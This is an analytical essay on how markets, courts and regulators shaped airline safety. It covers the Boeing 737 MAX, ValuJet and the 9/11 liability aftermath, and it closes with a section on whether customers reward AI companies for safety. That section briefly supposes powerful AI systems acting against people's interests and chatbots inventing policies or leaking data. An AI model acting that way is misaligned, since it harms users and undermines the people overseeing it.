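An airline that bears only 3% to 30% of the harm from a crash would be expected to run roughly two to six times the ideal risk. This is consistent with flying being about 39 times safer than it was in the 1970s, because better engineering lowers both the ideal risk and the risk that an airline chooses. But airlines' own losses look too small to explain the whole safety record, and regulation is the obvious candidate for the rest.

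### The safety record

In 1928 and 1929, US commercial aviation had about one accident for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's system would have nearly 7,000 fatal accidents a year, according to *Airline Safety* (Gattuso, 2013). US airlines had nine fatal accidents in the decade before its publication.

Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding, which MIT News' *Study* reports by decade:

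| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk falls by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade, but it still varies widely between countries. In 2018–2022 it was about 1 in 80 million in the two safest groups of countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil. In all other countries it was 36.5 times the risk in the safest group.

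By recent standards, 2025 was a bad year for airline safety. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights that year, which killed 394 people on board. The annual averages for 2021–2025 were six fatal accidents and 198 deaths. Over 77% of the deaths in 2025 were on two flights: Air India 171, and PSA Airlines 5342, which collided with an Army helicopter near Washington.

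ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counted only four fatal accidents but 387 deaths, according to its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also covers charters. ICAO's death total apparently includes the 19 people killed on the ground in the Air India crash. With so few accidents, a single crash can double a year's deaths, so averages over several years are more informative. By IATA's count, airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

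The trend alone doesn't show whether markets or regulators made flying safer, since airlines answered to both customers and regulators throughout. Barnett suggests the cause was a mixture of better technology, extensive training and rigorous work by government agencies, but his study measured the risk without testing explanations for it. A better approach is to look at what regulators did that airlines hadn't done for themselves.

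### What regulators added

According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety today, industry leaders pushed for the first federal aviation safety law in the United States because they thought aviation couldn't reach its commercial potential without federal action. President Calvin Coolidge signed the law, the Air Commerce Act, in May 1926.

The industry's shared reputation makes the request easier to understand. Almost anyone could carry paying passengers in a worn-out aircraft, and a crash could frighten customers away from careful operators too. The early airlines faced a skeptical public, had no liability insurance and lacked airports and marked routes, as the Coolidge Foundation notes. No airline had much reason to mark a route by itself, because a beacon guides competitors equally well. The government's new Aeronautics Branch finished lighting a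 transcontinental route in January 1929, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.* (Established companies may also like rules because they burden newcomers, so the request doesn't prove that the industry was public-spirited.)

The branch's first regulations also required federal licenses for aircraft in interstate commerce and for their pilots and mechanics. Passengers can't inspect an engine or examine a pilot, but government inspectors can do it for them, so passengers can assume that every airline meets a minimum standard.

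A minimum standard also limits cheating. An airline can skimp on maintenance while charging the normal fare, and Savage points out that one close to bankruptcy may never pay for the crashes that result. In a study of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose estimated that a fall in profitability from average to one standard deviation below average raised an airline's accident rate by 7.5%, though the effect appeared only at the small and mid-sized airlines in the sample. Future losses do little to deter a company that doesn't expect to survive, but an inspector can still ground its aircraft.

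The FAA's fines averaged only about $25,000 between 1990 and July 2006, and 57% were under $10,000, according to Funari (2011), in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*. Funari found that the fines had a negligible effect on the safety of major airlines. By contrast, ten more lawsuits in a quarter were associated with 0.5 to 1 fewer injuries later at an average airline.

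This is fairly weak evidence that courts did more than regulators. People tend to sue an airline after an unusually bad period, and its record would probably improve afterward even without lawsuits. Every airline in the sample also had to meet the FAA's standards, so comparing airlines with larger and smaller fines can't show how any of them would have behaved without those standards.

### Learning from crashes and near misses

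The companies that wanted federal licenses opposed federal crash reports. The 1926 Act required the Department of Commerce to investigate accidents and publish their causes. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) recounts that the department released a few detailed reports, but after pilots, manufacturers and operators protested, it published only statistics, twice a year. The department still gave some airlines its findings on their own crashes while withholding them from the victims' families.

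In January 1930, an airline's employees destroyed the wreckage of a fatal crash almost immediately after the bodies were removed. A department supervisor had given permission, explaining that "we are trying to sell aviation to the public". Senators and newspapers attacked the secrecy for months. The department changed its policy only after an airliner lost part of a wing over Kansas on March 31, 1931, and crashed, killing Knute Rockne, a famous football coach.

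An airline that publishes the cause of its own crash helps its rivals avoid the same mistake and gives the victims' lawyers evidence, so few airlines would do it voluntarily. An official report lets every airline learn from the crash. It also helps customers and investors tell carelessness from bad luck, which they must do to punish the right company.

Still, the defenders of secrecy made a serious argument that witnesses would speak more freely if nobody could use their words in court. In one case, investigators couldn't explain a crash until a friend of the dead pilot told them in confidence that the two had been drinking. As a compromise, Senator Hiram Bingham proposed in 1929 to publish the accident reports but keep them out of lawsuits. US law now similarly bars the official accident report from suits for damages.

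Investigators also need to be independent of the agency that writes the rules and runs air traffic control, because that agency may have contributed to a crash. Congress moved investigations to a new National Transportation Safety Board in the 1960s and later separated the board completely from the Department of Transportation.

As crashes became rarer, near misses became more valuable as a source of lessons. But a pilot who reports a mistake risks punishment. From 1968 to 1971, people who reported near midair collisions had immunity from penalties, and the number of reports rose from 559 in 1965 to 2,230 in 1968. When the immunity ended, reports fell by 83% in one year, from 1,350 to 231, according to McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*. The skies can't have become that much safer in a year, so most of the drop was probably due to people not reporting near misses.

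NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential safety reports for the FAA since 1976. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes how analysts combine such reports with other data to find problems before they cause accidents. Customers can't react to a near miss they never hear about, so confidential reporting gives airlines information that the market wouldn't produce.

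By the 1980s and 1990s, the US accident rate was barely falling. Stolzer, Halford and Goglia note that, with traffic set to grow, a flat rate meant more fatal accidents every year. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the risk of death by 80% in ten years. Its members study pooled data, choose the most valuable fixes and mostly adopt them voluntarily.

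The team dealt with two problems that no airline could solve alone. One airline has too few accidents to learn much from, and it has little reason to pay for research that its rivals can use. The US risk fell by roughly the target amount. The largest worldwide improvement in Barnett's table also came in this period, between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017. Aircraft and training were improving as well, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the team.

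### What happened after deregulation?

Deregulation in 1978 left the safety rules in place. Critics expected airlines to cut corners as competition pushed fares down. McKenzie gives annual averages for major US airlines on domestic routes before and after:

| | 1955–1977 | 1978–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| Fatal accidents | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Deaths | 168.2 | 121.9 |

Accidents fell by more than half although people flew much more. In 1988 air travel was 41% above its earlier trend.

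The comparison overstates deregulation's effect on safety, though, because flying was already becoming safer. Rose extended the earlier trend in accident rates and found that the rates for 1978–1986 were close to it or slightly below. McKenzie, who favors deregulation, and William Shughart also found no effect on deaths per passenger-mile. Insurers apparently weren't worried, since one estimate McKenzie cites puts their rates 22% lower than they would have been without deregulation. Deregulation probably had little effect on safety in either direction.

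New airlines may be an exception. Barnett and Mary Higgins found that the established airlines' record had improved but that 19 new jet airlines had unusually many accidents. They concluded that deregulation had made flying more dangerous overall. McKenzie objects that they gave deregulation no credit for the improvement at established airlines. Another study, covering 1982–1985, found no statistically significant difference in safety between new and established airlines, and the new ones seemed to spend a larger share of their resources on maintenance. Savage found that the airlines that entered in the early 1990s were noticeably less safe.

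Deregulation probably also saved lives on the roads, because cheaper flights drew people out of their cars. McKenzie and John Warner estimate that it saved just under 1,700 lives a year, while a more conservative calculation by McKenzie gives 27. These estimates are too far apart to rely much on either, but the mechanism is plausible, and it can also be a reason not to adopt a safety rule. The Cato Institute notes that in 2005 the FAA decided not to require child safety seats on aircraft because some families would have driven instead of buying an extra ticket.

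The deregulation test shows that airlines can compete hard on price and keep getting safer while a regulator enforces minimum standards. It can't show what they would have done without those standards, because deregulation left them in place. Competition also pushed airlines to cut costs but gave passengers more alternatives after a crash, and these opposite effects on safety may have canceled out. The government's role changed too, since it fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981 and had fewer controllers for most of the decade.

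### Why airlines don't compete on safety

In theory, airlines should offer different levels of safety to avoid a price war. In Savage's model of a route with two airlines, one safer and more expensive than the other, a passenger is indifferent between them when

θ = (p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>L</sub>) / (S<sub>H</sub> − S<sub>L</sub>)

Here p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>L</sub> are the fares of the safer and the less safe airline, S<sub>H</sub> and S<sub>L</sub> are their chances of completing a flight without a crash, and θ is the dollar value that the passenger puts on avoiding a crash. Suppose the safer airline charges $1 more and its risk is lower by 1 in 10 million. Everyone who values avoiding a crash at more than $10 million will choose it, and everyone else will choose the cheaper one. Both airlines' margins grow as the safety gap widens, so in theory they should be as different as possible.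 (This works only if passengers' values vary enough. The most cautious passengers must value safety roughly twice as highly as the least cautious.)

Major US airlines don't compete on safety, and their safety records are statistically indistinguishable. Since passengers can't tell which airline is safer, a safer airline couldn't charge extra for its safety. Airlines find it easier to compete on schedules and frequent-flier programs, which passengers can see.

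Airlines with indistinguishable records may not be equally safe. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year and has the recent worldwide rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. It would have about 1.8 fatal accidents per decade on average, while an airline of the same size with twice the risk would have 3.6. If accidents happen at random, there is a 29% chance that the safer airline will have at least as many in a decade as the more dangerous one, so a passenger comparing ten years of data could easily choose the wrong airline.

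Passengers also have less to gain from choosing a safer airline than they once did. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, halving a risk of 1 in 80 million is worth about 8 cents a flight. Halving the worldwide risk of the 1970s would have been worth about $19. An airline can hardly market a benefit of 8 cents, even if dread makes passengers value safety at ten times that amount.

Dread affects the industry as a whole more than it affects competition within it. Almost everyone wants flying to be very safe, which leaves few customers for an airline that offers cheap, risky flights. Advertising safety can also backfire. Airbus withdrew an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's after many airlines, the customers it was meant to impress, objected.

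Regulation narrows the range further by keeping out the least safe airlines. Safety differs much more between groups of countries than within them. For 2000–2007, Savage cites a death risk per flight of about 1 in 14 million in traditional first-world countries and 1 in 800,000 in the poorest group. That difference is worth about $15 a flight at the same value per death, and Savage expects safety to matter when airlines from these groups compete on a route. He attributes the difference to the higher level of all kinds of risk in poor countries. Weak oversight may also contribute, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of poverty.

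Crews give airlines another reason to be careful. Pilots and flight attendants share the passengers' risk on every flight and know far more than passengers do about fatigue, training and the condition of the aircraft. A pilot can refuse to take off, and a union can make a complaint expensive to ignore. Crews' concern for their own safety therefore protects passengers too, but only partly, because the executives who set budgets and the engineers who design aircraft are usually on the ground, and a pilot can't detect every hidden defect.

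### Aviation's own use of AI

If competition were going to erode aviation safety, it would likely do so when companies adopt new technology that promises lower costs. Will Hunt interviewed practitioners about AI and automation in aviation for a 2020 study, described in Gupta's *Research summary* (2020). He found little evidence of a race to the bottom on safety and some evidence of a slow race to the top. Companies used AI to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions, but held back from giving it full control of a flight. They also invested in testing voluntarily.

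Hunt's findings partly support the market explanation. Although thin profit margins and fierce competition gave aviation companies a strong reason to automate quickly, the recent Boeing 737 MAX crashes had shown them how damaging a failure could be. But certification is also long and expensive, and companies hesitated to deploy AI until regulators had agreed on standards. The study also found, tentatively, that military aviation was even more cautious about automation than commercial aviation. Air forces don't sell tickets, so fear of losing customers can't be the only reason for caution. The study relied on interviews with people in the industry, who may have made it sound more careful than it is.

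### How markets and regulators depended on each other

Gattuso argues in defense of markets that "no one makes money by putting passengers in danger". The best evidence for a milder version of this claim is that airlines pay for safety work that no government requires, and small fines can't explain why. For example, IATA runs its own safety audit, and audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Part of that gap is probably because safer airlines find the audit easier to pass.

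Regulators have a stronger claim than markets to have made flying safe, because companies' own incentives repeatedly fell short of what safety required. In the 1920s, those incentives led to too few beacons and no public crash reports. Later, fear of punishment kept near misses secret. Regulators provided minimum standards and shared information, which reduce risk at every airline, even one going bankrupt.

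The market worked better because of the regulators. Passengers can buy the cheapest ticket without studying maintenance records because they trust the minimum standard. A careful airline doesn't have to worry that a rival will undercut it by skipping required inspections. Regulators also relied on the companies, which employ most of the engineers, hold most of the data and pay for most of the improvements. If crashes had cost airlines nothing, the FAA would have had to use fines, which averaged $25,000, to force every improvement on companies that gained nothing from it.

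The industry came to want some of the oversight it had resisted. In the 1920s, its protests kept crash reports secret. In 2026, IATA complained that governments had completed only 63% of the reports due from investigations in 2019–2023, and only 19% in Africa. Its director general called on governments to publish the rest.

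## When did the incentives fail in aviation?

Market incentives failed when Boeing sold the 737 MAX with a fatal flaw. Aircraft manufacturers should face the strongest market pressure because their customers are expert buyers, but hardly anyone who could have punished Boeing knew about the flaw in time. The incentives are also weak when an airline is close to bankruptcy and has little left to lose, or when a disaster, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, is too large for any airline to pay for.

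### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, which competes with Boeing's 737. Developing a completely new aircraft would have cost Boeing about $10–12 billion. In August 2011, Boeing announced that it would put new engines on the 737 instead, at an estimated 10–15% of that cost (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025, *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*). By the end of 2017, customers had ordered more than 4,300 of the new model.

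Boeing mounted the new engines higher and farther forward, which made the aircraft less stable in some situations. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

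Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. Southwest ordered 280, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $280 million with this customer alone. Boeing left the MCAS software out of the pilots' handbook. It also didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny, according to *Guilt through association* (Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin, 2021).

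The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames both Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. (The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, as reported in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.)

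On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot traveling in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but not how the crew had regained control. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total to 346.

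After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA still let it fly while Boeing worked on new software. LeCun's answer that "you just don't build it" doesn't address the stage when the product is already on sale and withdrawing it is very expensive.

### What the crashes cost Boeing

Divakaruni and Navarro cite a 2020 press estimate that the crashes cost Boeing $21 billion directly, plus up to $60 billion from 1,200 canceled orders. They describe the $21 billion as fines, compensation and legal fees, but much of it was the cost of disrupted production. In January 2020 Boeing itself expected direct costs of $18.6 billion, which is the source of the airline and production figures here:

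| Type of cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Penalties: two criminal fines and a securities settlement | $0.7 billion |
| Damages: two funds for the victims' families | $0.9 billion |
| Damages: private settlements with families | Undisclosed |
| Damages: compensation to airlines | $8.3 billion |
| Lost business: disrupted and more expensive production | $10.3 billion |
| Lost business: canceled orders | Up to $60 billion in sales |

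The last row isn't comparable with the others. Boeing doesn't have to build aircraft that nobody buys, so at a profit margin of 10%, for example, $60 billion in lost sales would cost it $6 billion in profit. The pandemic also led airlines to cancel orders in 2020.

The damages paid to families are uncertain because most settlements are secret. Two Chicago juries awarded $49.5 million and $29 million in 2026 for deaths on the Ethiopian flight, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). At $29 million for each of the 346 deaths, Boeing would have owed about $10 billion. The newer of the two funds holds $444.5 million, or about $1.3 million per victim, and payments were due to begin in September 2026, according to Ryan's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026).

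### Did the market work late, or fail to deter?

If each death counts as a loss of $5–13 million, the 346 deaths come to $1.7–4.5 billion. Boeing's direct costs were at least four times that. Airlines also lost the use of their aircraft, and Divakaruni and Navarro find that fares on Southwest's affected routes rose by about $4. But Boeing bore a much larger share of the total harm than the 3–30% estimated for Jeju Air, and it still took too little care.

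One explanation is that Boeing's managers underestimated the risk. If they had expected a disaster to cost $20 billion, giving Southwest its $280 million discount so that pilots could learn about MCAS would have been worth it as long as this lowered the chance of a disaster by more than 1.4 percentage points. Either they thought the risk was smaller than that, or they never made the comparison. Even a huge potential loss doesn't deter a company whose managers think it will never happen.

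The people who made the decisions also had much less to lose than the company. Boeing dismissed its chief executive in December 2019, but he left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

The view that the market worked late has some merit. After the second crash, customers canceled orders and investors sold shares, even in some airlines that flew only Boeing aircraft, as Cioroianu and colleagues found. But regulators around the world had grounded the MAX, and the grounding accounts for most of the direct costs. Passengers showed little sign of avoiding the plane. Older evidence is ambiguous in the same way. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its market value in the four days after the 1979 DC-10 crash, and another 10% when the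 FAA withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Rose doubts that the loss is good evidence for the power of reputation, because investors may have been reacting to what the FAA did or might do.

Airlines are expert customers, but they hadn't detected the problem beforehand either, so they couldn't negotiate over it. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are suing Boeing, alleging that it overstated the MAX's safety when it sold them the aircraft, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

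### The criminal case and Boeing's later record

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer prosecution if the company met certain conditions. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper program to prevent and detect fraud, according to the case history in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

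Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but the court rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the Justice Department instead agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and its own safety measures. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). Some accounts treat the plea as final, including the Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), which uses the case as a warning about AI companies and was published before the court rejected the deal.

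Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, but he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction for its conduct.

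Boeing's later record suggests that even these enormous costs changed the company slowly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but federal investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. More than a dozen lawsuits followed, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*. The FAA also limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

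One manufacturing error is weak evidence about a company's overall safety. Boeing had also corrected MCAS, which now compares both sensors. But the missing bolts and the broken agreement both came after the company had lost about $20 billion, when its incentive to be careful should have been strongest. The loss may even have made improvement harder by leaving Boeing less money to spend on better production.

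### Airlines with little left to lose

Savage calls it "avaricious" cheating when an airline near bankruptcy skimps on accident prevention because it doesn't expect to pay for a later crash. The airline may also skimp in the hope of surviving until business improves. Savage adds that a healthy airline may do the same to raise its share price, attract a buyer or show that a merger has produced the promised savings.

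Suppose (with invented numbers) that an airline can save $4 million a year by cutting maintenance, which raises its annual chance of a crash from 1% to 3%. If a crash would cost it $300 million, the cut adds $6 million to its expected losses, so a solvent airline shouldn't make it. An airline with only $50 million left to lose is partly judgment-proof, so the cut adds just $1 million to its expected losses and leaves it $3 million ahead. It also has a 91% chance of getting through three years without a crash, compared with 97% for a careful airline, so its safety record is unlikely to reveal the cut.

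Airlines can also underspend on safety without meaning to. Nobody can say exactly how much riskier a particular budget cut makes an airline, so a maintenance chief has trouble arguing against the cut. New airlines may spend too little on prevention because they are inexperienced.

Rose's data fit this account moderately well. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) relates each airline's accidents to its profits in the previous year, so the cost of a crash can't have lowered those profits. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which counts against the idea that what explains it is some managers being good at both profits and safety. An airline whose operating margin rose from 5% to 10% would have about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones.

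Among the smallest airlines in the sample, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. The most profitable large airlines, however, reported more incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ because they can raise money more easily and the FAA may watch them more closely. For the average airline, the effect on accidents is modest. A one-standard-deviation fall in margin undoes roughly one year of the industry's safety progress.

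Later studies found mixed results. Savage reports that a study of US airlines from 1980 to 2002 closely matched Rose's results. In Canada, by contrast, smaller airlines with higher margins had more accidents. But Canadian airlines whose debts exceeded their assets were less safe. This is the better test of the theory, because the owners of those airlines had the least to lose.

A study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than their target, according to BYU News. Perhaps managers are most tempted to cut corners when a small saving would let them reach the target. An airline in that position is more like Savage's healthy airline, which is trying to please investors, than his bankrupt one.

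### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-cost airline that began flying in 1993, is often cited as an airline that cut corners to save money. On May 11, 1996, one of its DC-9s caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The cargo included old oxygen generators, which produce intense heat when they go off. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had packed them without the required safety caps and labeled them empty.

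ValuJet made more than $60 million in 1995 while growing very quickly, so it wasn't in financial distress. It is a better example of what Savage calls involuntary cheating by a newcomer, and it belongs to the generation of new airlines that he found less safe. ValuJet contracted out its heavy maintenance, which kept its costs low but made it harder to know whether the work was done properly. Its contract with SabreTech set a penalty of $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late, so SabreTech had a clear incentive to hurry and a much weaker one to be careful.

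In its 1997 report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed SabreTech, ValuJet's poor supervision of its contractors, and the FAA. After a cargo fire in 1988, the board had recommended smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in this type of cargo hold, but the FAA had decided that they weren't worth the cost. In February 1996, an internal FAA review had suggested that ValuJet might need immediate recertification. Passengers didn't know this, and they could take the airline's license as a sign that it met the minimum standard. When inspectors don't do their job, passengers' trust in that standard helps a substandard airline attract customers.

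Regulators and customers punished ValuJet after the crash. The airline stopped flying for over three months under an agreement with the FAA. In 1997 it merged with the owner of a smaller airline, AirTran, and took the AirTran name. Even if passengers can recognize a notorious airline, it can escape some of its bad reputation by changing its name.

### September 11 and harm to outsiders

On September 11, 2001, hijackers killed 2,977 people with four airliners. Of the victims, 246 were passengers or crew, and the other 92% were on the ground. Most of the harm therefore fell on third parties, though this was an attack rather than an accident.

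Before the September 11 attacks, airlines were responsible for screening passengers. The FAA set the rules, and the airlines usually hired private companies to do the work (9/11 Commission, 2004). An airline that spent more on screening would pay the whole cost and perhaps annoy its customers with longer lines, while much of the benefit would go to other people. With these incentives, the airlines bought cheap screening. In June 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that screeners often earned close to the minimum wage and that their turnover averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports.

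Officials had proposed stricter security several times. In 1992 the FAA proposed criminal background checks for everyone with access to secure areas of airports. Airlines and airports objected, and the final rule in 1995 required checks mainly for people with unexplained gaps in their employment history. Regulators rejected a 1993 proposal to ban all knives, partly because more alarms would have made checkpoints more crowded. In 1997 a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore called for screening companies to be certified, but the FAA still had no final rule in force on September 11.

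Better-paid screeners might not have stopped the hijackers, since the rules allowed knives with blades under four inches. Airline staff or the airlines' computer system selected ten of the nineteen hijackers for extra scrutiny, but the airlines only screened their checked bags or held the bags until the passengers had boarded, because the system was designed to stop bombs. The government shares the blame for these rules, but they also suited airlines that wanted to avoid delays.

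Each hijacked aircraft had about $1.5 billion of liability insurance, or $6 billion for all four. Valued at $5 million to $13 million per death, the loss of life alone came to between $15 billion and $39 billion. The destruction of the World Trade Center added many billions. A federal judge ruled in 2003 that the airlines owed a duty of care to people on the ground. With no limit on liability, a finding of negligence could easily have bankrupted American and United, and the victims would still have received only part of what a court awarded them.

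Within days of the September 11 attacks, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were withdrawing cover for damage to third parties from war and terrorism. They soon offered it again, but only up to $50 million per event, for an extra $1.25 per passenger. Many airlines needed far more cover than that to fly legally or to comply with their aircraft leases, so governments had to provide it. In the United States, the FAA sold airlines this insurance until 2014.

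The Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act became law on September 22, eleven days after the attacks. It gave airlines $5 billion in grants and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited their liability for the attacks to the insurance they already had. For terrorist attacks in the following 180 days, the government could cap an airline's liability to third parties at $100 million and pay the rest itself. Congress later extended this provision.

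The same law created a fund for people injured in the attacks and for the families of those killed. Claimants didn't have to prove fault, but they generally had to give up their right to sue the airlines. About 97% of eligible families joined. The fund paid out about $7 billion of public money, including an average of about $2 million for each death. Most of the remaining lawsuits settled, and no jury ever decided whether the airlines had been careless.

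September 11 is therefore the closest aviation has come to a catastrophe beyond liability. Most of the victims had no business relationship with the airlines, the harm was larger than the airlines or their insurers could pay for, and the government covered much of the difference. The attacks are an imperfect analogy for an accident because the harm was deliberate. But a company's precautions can affect how easy an attack is, and the airlines had little reason to consider people on the ground when deciding how much to spend on them.

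The rescue was reasonable once the attacks had happened, because bankrupting the airlines would have stranded millions of travelers without fully compensating the victims. But companies that expect a rescue have less reason to prevent the next catastrophe, a form of moral hazard. Congress reduced this problem for airport screening in November 2001 by creating a federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, to take over the job from the airlines.

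## Do customers reward AI companies for safety?

Airline passengers almost never experience a serious failure, but people who use AI models see mistakes frequently and often suffer the consequences. A company that puts a chatbot on its website wants it to follow instructions, and doesn't want it to invent a refund policy or reveal another customer's address. An AI developer that prevents these failures can charge more or win more business. Much safety work therefore also improves the product, which is the best reason to think customers reward it.

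### Safety as product quality

The broad version of this view, which *Radical Optionality* calls "Let the Market Handle It," is that competition will push AI companies toward safety, so governments don't need to intervene. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the reasoning with aircraft. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably don't crash, he would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. He would expect something similar with AI unless there is a good counterargument. One difficulty is that people can only avoid a danger they have noticed.

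The history of chatbots supports the argument that customers reward AI companies for preventing everyday failures. A newly trained language model continues text in the style of its training data. In *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak calls such a model an imitation of all of humanity. Developers turn the model into an assistant partly by training it on people's ratings of its answers. This training also makes harmful and biased answers less common, and few businesses would buy a model without it.

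Customers want a model that does what they ask, though, which isn't always what everyone else wants. Some customers are scammers, and a model that follows instructions perfectly is more useful to them.

Barak suggests sorting AI risks by whether the free market and better technology shrink or enlarge them. Sometimes a company's financial interest coincides with safety, sometimes it is unrelated, and sometimes it is directly opposed. Likewise, a more capable model may be safer, no safer or more dangerous. He doesn't fill in a grid, but his examples and a few additions suggest one:

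| Risk | Does profit favor safety? | Does better technology help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented answers | Yes, since customers bear much of the loss | Mostly |
| Unfair automated decisions | Not always, since fairness can conflict with profit | Not by itself |
| Hacking, scams and disinformation | Weakly, since the attacker may be the one paying | Unclear, since attackers and defenders both gain |
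| Powerful systems that act against people's interests | Only if customers notice in time | It may increase the risk |

The product-quality argument is strong in the first row and gets weaker further down. Many of the failures that worry people most about frontier AI are in the last two rows.

### The case of self-driving cars

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents and that regulation should fill the gaps. They write that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense".

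Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is four self-driving car companies. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record and shut down. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause commercial success in this industry.

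Cruise's failure is a doubtful example of customer pressure. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the curb, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Cruise paid the victim roughly $10 million. California regulators fined the company because it had not been fully truthful about the accident, and its owner, General Motors, closed Cruise in December 2024.

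The victim was a bystander, and there is little sign that passengers abandoned Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that losing its license was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. Regulators turned the accident into a commercial disaster, as they did with the grounding of the 737 MAX. Four companies are also a small sample, and Tesla now runs robotaxis in Texas, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*.

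Still, a company that expects such treatment has a strong reason to be careful. A column in Semafor argues that a single death could shut Waymo down, and that this is why Google took so long to offer the service widely. According to Noema, Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving in June 2026 after several cars malfunctioned. If one death really could close the company, its loss (D in Savage's model) would far exceed the harm (H), and under that model the company would be too cautious. The Semafor column cites a 2017 RAND report, which found that companies could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths over three decades by releasing self-driving cars as soon as they drove a little better than people, instead of waiting for a much safer version.

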